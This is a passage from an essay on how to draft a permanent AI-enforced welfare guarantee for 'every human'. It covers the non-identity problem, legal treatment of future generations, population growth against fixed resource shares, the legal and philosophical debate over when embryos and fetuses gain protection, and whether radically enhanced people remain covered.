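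The dispute also affects who can cancel the guarantee. Suppose every living beneficiary votes to close the fund and divide the money. If people have no claim before birth, everyone with a claim has agreed, and the enforcer may pay out. If the enforcer already has duties based on the rights that later people will have, the living cannot waive those duties. The makers should say which they intend, because an AI that had to infer this from the word "human" could reasonably reach either conclusion.

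### When the guarantee changes who is born

A harder problem is the *non-identity problem*, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, if conception had been delayed by even a split second, a different sperm would very probably have reached the egg, and a different person would have been born. Large policies change when people conceive and with whom, so over time they change who exists. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

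Suppose the makers of the guarantee must choose between two payment plans. *Steady* pays each person $40,000 a year indefinitely. *Spend* pays each person $60,000 a year for a century, after which the fund can afford only $10,000 a year. The higher income under *Spend* leads people to move, retire and start families at different times than they would under *Steady*, so different children are born. By year 150, nobody alive under one plan would have existed under the other.

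The makers choose Spend. Ada is born in year 150 and lives on $10,000 a year, poor but glad to be alive. She complains that the makers harmed her. They left a reply with the enforcer that she would never have been born under Steady, and that Spend did not make her worse off because her life is worth living. This reply also answers the same complaint from everyone else alive in year 150, and the early generations were better off under Spend. So if a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for somebody, the makers did nothing wrong.

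Parfit's own example has the same structure. A community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves later generations much worse off. He thought such a large fall in the quality of life must give people some moral reason not to use up the resources.

The problem applies to the wording of the guarantee as well as to the payments. Any guarantee on this scale would change people's incomes, and so which children they have. If a careless definition excludes someone born long afterwards, that person would probably never have been born under a more careful one.

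Some philosophers accept that such choices are not wrong. This view has some appeal in private life, where few people think their parents should have married other people to produce healthier children. It is much harder to accept when people are setting the income of everyone who will ever live.

Others drop the assumption that a wrong choice must be worse for somebody. According to *total utilitarianism*, we should bring about as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. Steady would probably be better than Spend under this theory, but the theory has an awkward consequence for an open class. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of two trillion. By this standard, the second population is better, although its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the *repugnant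 conclusion*. An enforcer that followed the theory would have a reason to keep adding people until everyone was nearly destitute.

A more promising reply is that someone can wrong you without making you worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but it still violated his rights. Ada could likewise argue that her rights were violated because the guarantee promised every human a decent standard of living and she doesn't have one, whatever would have happened under Steady.

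Parfit objected that people like Ada, who are glad to exist, might waive the right. But some might not, and the makers could write the guarantee so that nobody can waive it. There is also the argument about the toy. Nobody could ever have given Ada a decent income, because she exists only under Spend, which leaves no money for it.

Gosseries has a partial answer to this. He imagines a father who drives to work when he could have cycled. When his seventeen-year-old daughter asks why he polluted the air, he replies that if he had cycled, he would have come home at a different time and she would not exist. Gosseries accepts this excuse for trips before her conception but not for later ones, because by then her identity was settled and the driving only made her air dirtier. He concludes that the father should make up for the earlier pollution too, so that by the end of his life he has left her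 air as clean as he owed her.

A permanent enforcer is in the father's position throughout everyone's life. Once Ada has been conceived, it has no excuse for failing to provide her with the promised standard while it has the means. If the money is already gone, it can't make up the difference, so Ada needed someone to protect the fund before she was conceived. Gosseries accounts for this earlier protection with a chain of overlapping generations. Each generation has duties to the next, including a duty not to leave it an unfair burden in providing for the one after. People alive in year 90 could therefore object, on their own behalf, to a plan that will soon force them to choose between their income and their children's.

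The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other replies. Some philosophers argue that the non-identity problem rests on a mistake about probability. When the makers chose Spend, Ada's birth was extremely unlikely under either plan, so it is not obvious that Spend gave her a better chance of existing. This reply works for only some cases. Others judge the choice by its motives, and would condemn makers who chose Spend out of greed. But showing that the makers were bad people does not give Ada a claim to an income.

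A drafter should define a breach by what each person receives at each date. "Nobody shall be worse off because of this guarantee" would give almost no protection to anyone born long after the creation date, whereas "At all times, every living human shall have at least this much" does not depend on who would otherwise have existed. The makers would still want a separate rule against harming people who already exist. Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What is Intergenerational Justice?*, asks how considerations of justice and of harm could work together once philosophers separate them, and drafters who include both rules would have to answer that question.

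### What the law says about future people

Constitutions often mention future people but seldom make them rights-holders. *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations* (Koessler and Araújo 2021) counted 70 constitutions that refer to future generations or posterity, almost a third of those in force. Most of the references are part of a state duty to protect the environment or natural resources. *The Future Rights of Present Generations* (Gallarati) later put the figure at more than 80. *Constitutions and Future Generations* (Gosseries 2008) cites the constitutions of Japan, Norway and Bolivia as examples that go further. Article 11 of Japan's confers fundamental human rights on the people of "this and future generations", though this might only mean that each generation will have the rights in its turn.

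In 2021 the German Federal Constitutional Court considered both living and future people in the *Neubauer* case. According to the law professor Gerd Winter, the complainants included minors and adults. Most lived in Germany, and some lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. They argued that Germany's 2019 climate law did too little to cut emissions.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) states in its first headnote that the constitutional protection of life and health can create "an objective duty to protect future generations". In German constitutional law, an objective duty binds the state without giving any individual a matching right. The judges explained that people not yet born do not yet have fundamental rights, either as a group or individually.

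The complainants won based on their own rights. The law let Germany use so much of its remaining carbon budget by 2030 that the emissions cuts needed afterwards could restrict almost every kind of freedom, and the younger complainants would live through those cuts. The court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), reports that the judges found the law unconstitutional because it did not sufficiently specify emissions cuts from 2031 onwards, and that they rejected the rest of the complaints.

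The court treated future people as the objects of a duty, though commentators sometimes describe the case as a victory for the rights of future generations. Future people benefited because living people could complain about the same policy. The method is close to Gosseries's chain of generations and has a similar limit. A child can complain about what will happen in her own lifetime, but not about a plan that will ruin the fund in three hundred years.

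The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), written by a group of human rights experts, take the opposite view. They treat future people as rights-holders, partly on the ground that no human rights treaty limits its protection to people now alive. Like Feinberg, they recognize no right to come into existence, and they state that they give embryos and fetuses no right to be born. The principles do not bind any state.

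Governments have been more cautious. In September 2024, UN member states adopted a *Declaration on Future Generations*, which defines future generations as those that do not yet exist. The states made a political commitment to safeguard the "needs and interests" of these generations but did not declare them rights-holders.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate. Its individual side protects particular people, and its collective side protects an interest that present and future generations share. The collective side comes closer to the Maastricht position, because future people share in the right as part of humanity. But the opinion does not give a particular unborn person a claim of their own.

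The UN General Assembly expressly asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences for people in future generations. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other legal rules. It said states must take the interests of future people into account when they make climate policy, but it did not go as far as finding that future people hold rights.

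The makers of a guarantee could adopt the Maastricht position, since they are writing a new promise that need not fit older law. They would still need somebody to bring complaints on behalf of people not yet born. In *Constitutions and Future Generations*, Gosseries discusses giving future people a representative with a clearly defined mandate. Under a guarantee, the representative's main job would be to challenge any spending plan that the fund cannot sustain.

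### How growth in numbers changes each share

If the class is open, the value of a share depends on how many people join. Suppose a fund starts with a value of *V*₀ per person. It grows at a rate *g* each year after payouts, and the population grows at a rate *n*. After *t* years the whole fund is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large and there are (1 + *n*)^*t* times as many people, so the value per person is:

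- *V*ₜ = *V*₀ × ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *n*))^*t*

If a fund begins with $1 million per person and grows at 2 per cent a year while the population grows at 1 per cent, each person's share is worth about $2.7 million after a century. If the rates are reversed, each share is worth about $373,000 after a century and about $53 after a thousand years.

The enforcer can influence *g* through its payouts, because money it pays out no longer earns a return. If the fund earns 5 per cent a year and the population grows at 1 per cent, the enforcer can pay out about 4 per cent of the fund every year without reducing the value per person. If the population grows at 4 per cent, the enforcer can pay out only about 1 per cent. People alive now therefore bear part of the cost of future population growth by receiving smaller payments.

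In the very long run, *g* is likely to approach zero, because the accessible universe contains a finite amount of matter and energy. Any steady population growth will then shrink the shares toward zero. Even growth of 0.001 per cent a year multiplies a population about 22,000 times over a million years.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for what people should receive if advanced AI turns out well, and regard the case for each as weaker than for the one before:

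- everybody should have access to at least a "fantastically good life";
- everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them;
- "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, such as 10 per cent.

A quadrillionth is 1 part in 10¹⁵. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that humanity could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, a quadrillionth of all those stars is two million. Eight billion people with a quadrillionth each would together take only 0.0008 per cent of the total. Forethought notes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so their owner couldn't use most of the two million stars for a very long time.

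The promise can cover at most 10¹⁵ people, because by then their shares add up to everything. Starting from eight billion, the population would reach that number after ln(125,000)/ln(1 + *n*) years:

| Population growth per year | Years until the shares run out |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 11,700 |
| 0.5% | about 2,350 |
| 1% | about 1,180 |
| 2% | about 590 |

World population is growing at a little under 1 per cent a year, and the United Nations expects it to peak this century and then decline. Growth might not stay low if medicine ends ageing. If nobody died and each couple had three children, with thirty years between generations, the population would eventually grow by about 1.4 per cent a year. Digital minds could use up the shares after seventeen doublings if each copy counted as a person.

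These figures assume that a share returns to the common stock when its owner dies. If owners can leave their shares to anyone and every newborn still receives a new one, the shares run out even without population growth. A constant population of eight billion people who live eighty years has 100 million births a year, which would use up all 10¹⁵ shares in about ten million years.

If "incumbent humanity" means everyone alive on some fixed date, later births cannot use up the 10 per cent suggested for it. Divided equally among eight billion people, that share is 12,500 quadrillionths each, or 12,500 times the minimum. Everyone born later would have to draw on the other 90 per cent, and might ask why the earlier group deserved so much more than the minimum.

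### Who should bear the cost

One way to protect the shares is to limit reproduction. Bostrom and Shulman think that, without digital minds, a universal safety net would need such limits only in the very long run. The limits would burden people who want more children than the rule allows but not, if Feinberg is right, the children they never have.

If somebody has a child despite a birth limit and the enforcer excludes the child, it punishes someone who did nothing wrong. China's birth limits had this effect. At the 2010 census, about 13 million people in China had no household registration, many of them because their parents had broken the limits, and this made it hard for them to go to school or get medical care. A guarantee to every human would have to include such children and penalise the parents another way, for instance by reducing the parents' own payments to a level above the minimum.

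The makers could instead give shares only to the first generation and let children inherit them. The total would then stay at 0.0008 per cent however many people were born, and nobody would need to restrict births. But the shares would soon become unequal. If every couple in a family has *k* children, and each child marries someone with a share of the same size, each person's share after *m* generations is (2/*k*)^*m* of the original. After ten generations, a share would be about 1.7 per cent of the original with three children per couple, and 1,024 times the original with one.

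Under this rule, the descendants of large families would inherit smaller shares, though they did not choose how many siblings or cousins to have. Someone whose ancestors sold their shares would inherit nothing. The guarantee would no longer be a promise to every human. It would go only to the people alive on the creation date, much as Alaska's settlement went to the people on its first roll. Inheritance may be acceptable for passing on wealth above the minimum, but it can't ensure that everyone has the minimum.

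A floor defined by need guarantees each person enough for a decent life, rather than a fraction of the total. Bostrom and Shulman's "fantastically good life" is a generous version of this. If a decent life costs *c* and there are *N* people, the enforcer needs *Nc*. As *N* grows, the enforcer must take more from whoever holds wealth above the floor.

Such a floor can cover far more people than a promise of a quadrillionth each. According to Forethought, the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. If people could capture all of it, eight billion billion people could each have as much solar energy as there is per person on Earth today. That is 8,000 times the number the quadrillionth promise could cover, using the energy of a single star. But if the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach that number in about 2,080 years.

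A floor also works better than a fixed share when bad luck or earlier waste has reduced what is left. Truccone-Borgogno imagines two groups of countries sharing 300 units of a resource over three generations. Each group needs 25 units per generation and is entitled to 50. One group's first generation takes 100, so only 50 units remain for the two groups in the last generation. If the innocent group's descendants claimed all 50, the other group's descendants would have nothing to live on. Truccone-Borgogno argues that the change in circumstances overrides the original entitlement, so the innocent group has no right to recover everything it lost, although it may still deserve compensation. Similarly, an enforcer whose fund has shrunk should meet everyone's needs before it honours anybody's fixed share.

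A floor's weakness is that someone has to decide what people need. If the makers fix a list of goods on the creation date, later people may be stuck with an outdated idea of a decent life. If the floor rises with average income, it could become unaffordable sooner. Courts have been wary of this question too. The Ecologic Institute (2021) notes that the German judges in *Neubauer* left open whether the constitution contains a right to an ecological minimum standard of living, because they thought the state had not violated such a right even if it existed.

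Of the three remedies, a floor is the best starting point for a guarantee to every human, because people with plenty would have to pay before anyone had to forgo a child or go without. Limits on reproduction would still be needed eventually, since no economy can sustain a floor through endless exponential population growth. But the makers could allow limits only once the cost of the floor approaches what the economy can sustain, and require the enforcer to announce them at least a generation ahead. For ordinary human families, limits might not be needed for centuries.

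## Embryos and the point at which protection begins

An open class admits everyone who is human at any time, so the enforcer has to know when a new being first becomes human. In the formula for the open reading, this is the earliest time *t* at which *H*(*x*, *t*) is true. A descent rule has the same problem, because it admits the children of members without specifying when an embryo becomes a child.

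Suppose a couple has four embryos in a clinic's freezer. If protection begins at birth, the enforcer owes the embryos nothing yet. If it begins at fertilisation, the guarantee covers four more people, and the enforcer may have to stop the clinic from discarding them, or even find someone to carry them. If parents also collect an income for each child, the couple could increase their income by freezing more embryos.

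The point at which protection begins also determines what the enforcer does about abortion. If it protected life from fertilisation, it would have to prevent nearly all abortions for as long as the guarantee lasted, which people who do not regard a fetus as a person would see as permanent control over women's bodies. It would prevent none if it protected life only from birth, and people who do regard a fetus as a person would see that as permanent permission to kill.

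### The candidates

The best argument for starting protection at fertilisation is that a new organism begins then. Costa Rica's government made this argument before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in a dispute over in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the creation of embryos in a laboratory. It said that a fertilised egg and an adult are the same kind of complete organism at different stages, and that the egg already contains all the instructions for building the body. The Heritage Foundation's *The Right to Life in International Human Rights Law* adds the moral premise that everyone shares human nature equally and so has an equal claim to human rights.

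The main difficulty with starting protection at fertilisation is that many embryos, perhaps more than half, die naturally, most before anyone knows about the pregnancy. Toby Ord argued in 2008 that if embryos had the same moral status as adults, this would be one of the greatest problems in the world, yet hardly anyone treats it as one. Defenders of protection from fertilisation reply that a large share of infants used to die too, but that didn't mean infants didn't matter. This is a good reply for a rule against killing, but the example guarantee is a promise to provide for people, and an enforcer that owed help to every embryo would have to spend heavily on saving them.

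Implantation, when the embryo attaches to the wall of the uterus, begins about a week after fertilisation. An embryo currently has to implant to become a baby, and no ordinary test can detect a pregnancy before then. The objection to starting protection at this point is that implantation changes only the embryo's location. A newborn also needs someone else's help to survive. If engineers build an artificial womb, an embryo might grow into a baby without implanting in anyone.

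Until about fourteen days, an embryo can split into twins, and two embryos can fuse into one. A witness in the Costa Rican case said that an embryo of eight cells can divide into two groups of four that become identical twins, so there is no definite individual yet. But something that can divide may still be one thing until it does. If you cut a flatworm in half, you may get two flatworms, but there was one before you cut it. The argument from twinning would also count against uploads, since an engineer could turn one upload into two at any time.

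The argument for starting protection at sentience, the ability to have experiences, is that a being without any experiences cannot be a victim. Jacob Derin concludes that abortion cannot be wrong before the fetus is conscious. The start of sentience is hard to date. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded in 2022 that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks of pregnancy, while Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann argued in 2020 that some form of pain might be possible from 12 weeks.

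A fetus becomes viable when it could survive outside the womb. From then on, other people could keep it alive without using the woman's body, which is the strongest reason for starting protection there. From 1973 until 2022, the US Supreme Court let states ban most abortions only after viability. But when a fetus becomes viable depends on the medical care available nearby. In 1973 doctors usually placed viability at about 28 weeks of pregnancy, and in 2024 a baby born in Iowa at 21 weeks survived. An artificial womb could eventually make every embryo viable.

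Birth is easy to observe and date, and the enforcer can care for a newborn without controlling anyone else's body. *Fetal 'Personhood' on the Global Stage* argues that giving every stage of fetal life the rights of people already born makes no more sense than giving the dead the rights of the living. But a baby changes little in the minutes around its birth. If protection began at birth, an infant born at 23 weeks would have full protection and a far more developed fetus at 39 weeks would have none.

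### Losing a future and beginning to exist

The philosopher Don Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, tried to settle the question without deciding who counts as a person. He argued that the main reason it is wrong to kill an adult is that killing takes away the victim's future, with all the experiences, projects and enjoyments it would have contained. The grief of friends can't be the main reason, because it is also wrong to kill a hermit. Since a typical fetus has such a future too, Marquis concluded that abortion is nearly always as seriously wrong as killing an adult.

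This argument explains why it is wrong to kill babies, who cannot yet reason or make plans. It does not depend on species, so aliens with futures like ours would have the same protection. Marquis also answered the claim that only a conscious being can be a victim. If someone is unconscious for a month but would then recover, killing them during that month still wrongs them.

Marquis's critics ask whether contraception also takes away a future. Marquis replied that contraception has no victim, because before fertilisation there are hundreds of millions of sperm and one egg, and no particular pair loses a future. Alastair Norcross answered in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception* (1990) that the most promising candidate for a victim is a sperm and an egg together. IVF makes this objection harder to dismiss, because an embryologist can pick one sperm to inject into one egg, and anyone who stops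 the injection knows which pair will not join. A defender of Marquis would have to say that a sperm and an egg are two things, and that neither would have lived the later life. Marquis also left a possible exception for abortions so early that the fetus is "not yet definitely an individual", so his argument does not clearly protect a frozen embryo.

According to a review of his book *The Ethics of Killing*, Jeff McMahan holds that each of us is an embodied mind that began to exist when our organism gained the capacity for consciousness. He puts this sometime between 22 and 30 weeks after conception. On this view, we were never early embryos, and an abortion before that point prevents someone from coming into existence rather than killing someone like you or me.

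McMahan adds that losing a future is not equally bad for everyone. What matters is a being's *time-relative interest* in its future, which is stronger the closer the psychological ties between the being now and the person it would become. Roughly:

- strength of the interest = value of the future × strength of the psychological ties

An early embryo has no psychology, so it has no psychological ties to its future and no interest in living. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) contrasts this view with Marquis's: an early embryo loses nothing that matters to it, while death harms a late fetus or a newborn at least slightly.

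On McMahan's account, a newborn has a much weaker interest in living than an adult has, because its ties to its adult self are weak. He applies a separate requirement of equal respect to persons, but it doesn't cover newborns or people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. A guarantee of equal protection for every human from birth therefore needs some other foundation.

David DeGrazia, in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, defends the rival view that we are human organisms. On this view, we begin to exist at fertilisation or within about two weeks of it, long before we have minds. DeGrazia still thinks McMahan's account of interests can explain why death at that stage does little harm. A drafter therefore can't determine when protection begins from a theory of when we begin to exist. Someone can agree that an embryo is an early stage of a particular human being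 and still deny that we owe it the protection we owe a child.

### Deliberate vagueness in human rights law

Drafters of real guarantees have usually left this disagreement unresolved. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." It is unclear whether "born" limits human rights to people who have been born.

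Finegan (2016), in *International Human Rights Law and the "Unborn"*, disputes the view of Rhonda Copelon and others that the drafters chose "born" to exclude the fetus. Copelon and those who share her view point out that the drafters rejected a proposal to delete the word, and that the French delegate described freedom and equality as "inherent from the moment of birth". The Inter-American Court reads the history as they do.

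According to Finegan, the French delegate was answering the Soviet delegate, who had argued that equality came from the structure of the state rather than from birth. "Born" meant that people have rights by nature rather than from a government. It echoed the French declaration of 1789, under which men "are born and remain free and equal in rights". René Cassin, the French delegate who helped propose the word, supported rights for the unborn, as did the Chilean delegate. Finegan finds nobody who argued for keeping "born" to exclude the unborn.

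The delegates also rejected wording that would protect life "from the moment of conception", by six votes to two. Some wanted a shorter text, and others did not want to conflict with countries that allowed abortion in certain cases. The Chinese delegate said the article already contained the idea. The British delegate said people could read it that way but didn't have to. The delegates rejected a phrase protecting people "regardless of" their physical or mental condition by the same margin, though nobody now concludes they meant to exclude disabled people.

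Finegan finds it plausible either that the delegates left the matter to each state or that they omitted the phrase for brevity and presumed that the unborn had rights. Panasyuk (2024), in *The Right to Life of the Unborn in the Universal Declaration*, goes further and argues that the Declaration does cover the unborn, and that the drafters avoided saying so to make the text easier for states to accept. Finegan's account of the French remark convincingly shows that "born" was not meant to exclude the unborn, but it does not show that "human beings" included them. The delegates could agree on the text because each could read it in their own way.

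Later drafters did much the same. In 1957, when UN delegates were writing the treaty on civil and political rights, 31 voted against protecting life from conception, 20 voted for it and 17 abstained. The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) covers "every human being" under eighteen. According to *An international overview of child protection services to protect unborn children*, the convention's drafters considered the words "from the moment of his birth" but took them out. The preamble mentions care "before as well as after birth", but preambles do not bind states.

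The American Convention on Human Rights (1969) is unusual in mentioning conception. Under Article 4(1), the law must protect every person's right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights added "in general" to the first draft as a compromise, because several countries permitted some abortions. Brazil wanted to delete the whole phrase as too vague, while Ecuador wanted to delete only "in general".

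The 1969 conference did not consider IVF, which produced its first baby in 1978. In 2000 Costa Rica's constitutional court struck down the country's IVF rules because it read the Convention as requiring absolute protection for embryos from the moment of fertilisation. Couples who needed the treatment took the case, *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica*, to the Inter-American Court.

In 2012 the judges ruled for the couples by five votes to one. The drafters had used the single word "conception", but IVF later separated two events it could refer to, fertilisation and implantation, so the judges had to choose between them. They chose implantation, since an embryo that never implants cannot develop. They took "in general" to allow exceptions, and concluded that protection before birth should be gradual and incremental. They also held that an embryo was not a person under the Convention. The *Dissenting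 Opinion of Judge Eduardo Vio Grossi* (2012) held that conception meant fertilisation.

### Germany and Ireland

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, contains something close to a locked-in guarantee. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1. Neither article specifies when a human being first has dignity.

The Federal Constitutional Court first ruled on the protection of unborn life in 1975, after parliament legalised abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. *Fetal rights* quotes the judges as stating that human life exists "at least from the 14th day after conception". They held that dignity belongs to human life wherever it exists and that the state must protect a fetus even against its mother, so they struck the law down. They left open whether the fetus itself holds the right or the state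 only has an objective duty to protect it, the same kind of duty the court later recognised toward future generations.

After reunification, parliament passed a new law allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks if the woman had received counselling. In 1993 the court struck down much of this law too. The judges said that the unborn have dignity and their own right to life, and that abortion must remain unlawful in principle. But this time they allowed parliament not to punish a woman who had an early abortion after counselling. They reasoned that the protection of life does not always outrank other rights, and that a woman keeps her own rights during pregnancy. German law has followed this compromise since 1995.

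Article 1 cannot be amended, but people still dispute whom it covers, and those who want to change its reach have to influence who interprets it. In July 2025 the German parliament called off a vote on appointing the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf to the constitutional court. Conservative members objected partly to her view that there are good reasons to think the guarantee of dignity applies only from birth. She withdrew the following month.

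In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution. It recognised "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother, but did not define "unborn". Only another referendum could remove the amendment.

In *Roche v. Roche* (2009), a separated woman wanted to use three embryos left over from IVF treatment, and her husband refused. She argued that the state had to protect the embryos' lives. The Irish Supreme Court held that "the unborn" did not include embryos outside the womb. Several judges reasoned that the amendment balanced the life of the unborn against the mother's, and that this made sense only during pregnancy. They declined to rule on when life begins. The Chief Justice thought a court could not settle a question on which experts disagreed so widely.

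In March 2018 the same court ruled that the right to life was the only constitutional right the unborn had. Two months later, about 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the amendment, and the repeal took effect that September. Parliament then legalised abortion in the first twelve weeks. Supporters of repeal saw this as correcting a wrong to women, while opponents saw a majority removing protection from people who could not vote. Under a locked-in guarantee, neither side could have sought a change by referendum.

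### An old word and a frozen embryo

Alabama reached the opposite conclusion from Ireland about frozen embryos by interpreting an ordinary law. In 2020 a hospital patient wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room, picked up several embryos and dropped them. The parents sued under an 1872 statute that allows damages claims for the wrongful death of a "minor child". In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court held that the statute covers embryos outside the womb, because earlier rulings had extended it to unborn children and nothing in the text excluded embryos based on their location.

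Several clinics stopped offering IVF, since a routine accident could now lead to a lawsuit over a death. Within three weeks, the legislature gave providers and patients broad immunity from claims over the damage or death of an embryo, without deciding whether a frozen embryo is a child. An enforcer of a locked-in guarantee could not change the legal consequences of a definition in this way unless the makers of the guarantee had given it that power.

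### When technology changes what an embryo is

The rulings on frozen embryos concerned fertilised eggs. Scientists can now create structures that develop like embryos without fertilisation, and it has been difficult to keep legal definitions up to date.

The European Union's top court had to define "embryo" in a patent case, because an EU directive bars patents on industrial uses of human embryos but does not define the term. In *Brüstle v. Greenpeace* (2011), which concerned a patent on nerve cells grown from embryonic stem cells, the court adopted a broad definition, though it did not make embryos persons. The definition included any fertilised human egg, any egg into which scientists had transplanted the nucleus of a mature human cell, and any unfertilised egg they had stimulated to divide.

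As far as anyone knows, an unfertilised human egg that starts dividing cannot grow into a baby, because it lacks chemical marks that normally come with the father's DNA. International Stem Cell Corporation therefore challenged the broad definition of an embryo. In 2014, just over three years after adopting that definition, the court agreed that such an egg is not an embryo if, on current scientific knowledge, it lacks the inherent capacity to develop into a human being.

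The new test depends on what scientists know and can do. In 2022 researchers in Shanghai produced a mouse from a single unfertilised egg by editing the missing marks. If someone did the same with a human egg, a court would have to decide whether the egg's capacity to develop was its own or came from the editing.

Embryo models make it even harder to say when protection begins. Researchers grow these structures from stem cells, which can arrange themselves into something resembling an early embryo. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew human models resembling a fourteen-day embryo, without a sperm, an egg or a womb. That year, researchers in China transferred models made from monkey cells into eight female monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but none of the pregnancies lasted. Nobody has shown that a human model could become a baby.

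In 2023, Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed defining a human embryo as a group of human cells that has the potential to form a fetus if something performs the functions of the placenta and uterus. This definition covers both fertilised eggs and sufficiently good embryo models. To judge when a model has that potential without trying to make a baby, they suggested checking whether it develops normally in the laboratory up to a given stage, and whether models made the same way from animal cells can grow into living, fertile animals.

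Their definition bases protection on potential rather than on how something began, but potential is a matter of degree. Only one embryo model in a thousand might be able to form a fetus. Skin cells may also have this potential, in a loose sense, if a scientist can reprogram them into stem cells and assemble those into an embryo model. Because the definition covers "a group of human cells", it needs a limit on how much a scientist can do to the cells before the potential no longer counts as theirs.

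The 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, treated embryo models differently depending on whether they contained the supporting tissues an embryo needs. The ISSCR (2025) dropped that distinction and now recommends that every three-dimensional model have a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. It also prohibits transferring a model into a human or animal uterus, or growing one outside the body to the point where it might be viable. Scientists who follow these rules can't find out whether a model can become a person, but a guarantee meant to last a million years can't assume that everyone will follow guidelines.

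Countries classify embryo models differently. In 2021 Australia's regulator decided that models of a five-day embryo count as human embryos under Australian law. British embryo law does not cover embryo models, and researchers there have followed a voluntary code since 2024. The US ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos covers any "organism" derived from human gametes or ordinary body cells, so it covers a model only if the model is an organism. A guarantee that used each country's legal definition would give the same cells different rights in different countries.

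### Choosing an entry point

The table applies each candidate to a frozen embryo and to two fetuses at 20 weeks. The artificial womb is hypothetical for a human fetus, but a permanent guarantee would probably have to deal with it.

| Entry point | Frozen embryo | Fetus in a woman's womb | Fetus in an artificial womb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Implantation | Not protected | Protected | Unclear, if it never implanted in a uterus |
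| End of possible twinning | Not protected, since clinics freeze embryos within about a week | Protected | Protected |
| Sentience | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Viability | Not protected | Not protected | Protected, if survival in the machine counts |
| Birth | Not protected | Not protected | Unclear, unless the text defines birth |

A drafter can have different rights begin at different points. The claim to a decent standard of living can begin at birth, and the right to vote can begin at adulthood, as it does now. Before birth, a fetus receives food and shelter through the pregnant woman, so the enforcer can support it by supporting her. Starting the claim to a decent standard of living at birth removes any financial reason to stockpile embryos. People on both sides of the abortion debate could accept this starting point, because it leaves open whether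 a fetus has a right to life.

The text should define birth to include leaving an artificial womb alive, and should cover every human baby regardless of how its life began. A child who developed from an embryo model would then have the same claim as any other child, even if the model had never counted as an embryo. If the class also uses a descent rule, the drafter would have to ensure that it recognises such a child's parentage.

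Protecting welfare only from birth need not allow people to harm a future child during pregnancy. A child could have a claim against a clinic that carelessly damaged the embryo the child grew from, as with the prenatal injuries Feinberg discussed. This rule would not protect an embryo that is never born.

One option for life before birth is protection that increases in stages, as the Inter-American Court described. For example, the law could ban the sale of embryos from fertilisation onward, limit experiments after fourteen days, require pain relief once a fetus might be sentient, and restrict abortion more tightly after viability. Each argument for a particular starting point would then have some effect, and a mistake about one stage wouldn't determine the protection given at every other stage. But people who think all humans have equal status from fertilisation would object to giving younger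 humans less protection, and many defenders of abortion rights would object to restrictions at any stage. The text would also have to specify what happens when protecting the fetus threatens the woman's life or health, so that the enforcer doesn't have to guess.

The makers could instead leave life before birth out of the guarantee and let later legislatures decide. They should state this explicitly, because the drafting history of "born" shows how long people can argue about what a text leaves unsaid. Someone who believes a fetus has a right to life would not consider this neutral, since it would leave that right to a majority vote while everyone else's was secure. Someone who believes a woman has a right to end a pregnancy could make the same complaint about that right. Leaving the question open is still safer than permanently fixing a point in pregnancy while people disagree so deeply,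 because whichever side turned out to be right could still change the law.

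## Radically enhanced people and whether protection can be lost

Once the guarantee covers someone, its makers must decide whether anything short of death can end that protection. Take Mara, a beneficiary who accepts a thousand small changes to her genes, brain and body over a very long life. Suppose each one improves her memory by 1 per cent. Nobody would say that a 1 per cent better memory ends her humanity, but a thousand such improvements multiply it by about 21,000. The argument from gradual change concludes that she is human all the way through:

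- Before any change, Mara is human.
- If Mara is human after *k* changes, she is human after *k* + 1.
- So Mara is human after 1,000 changes.

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, compares this reasoning to the puzzle of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet heaps exist. The argument also works in reverse. Suppose we start with a being so altered that everyone agrees it isn't human, and undo one change at a time. If no single change matters, Mara was never human. The two conclusions can't both be right, so the second premise must fail at some step, even if nobody can find which one.

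We can tolerate a vague word in conversation, but an enforcer has to decide on each payment date whether to pay Mara. It could avoid deciding whether she is still human by asking whether she is the same individual who was once human, as the combined wording allows. Each change leaves nearly all of her memories and body in place, so she seems to be the same individual, at least until engineers start replacing her brain with electronics.

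### Permanent, bounded and rechecked status

The makers have three main options:

- *Permanent status*: anyone who has once qualified stays protected until death.
- *Bounded status*: people stay protected until they cross a limit in the text, and then lose protection for good.
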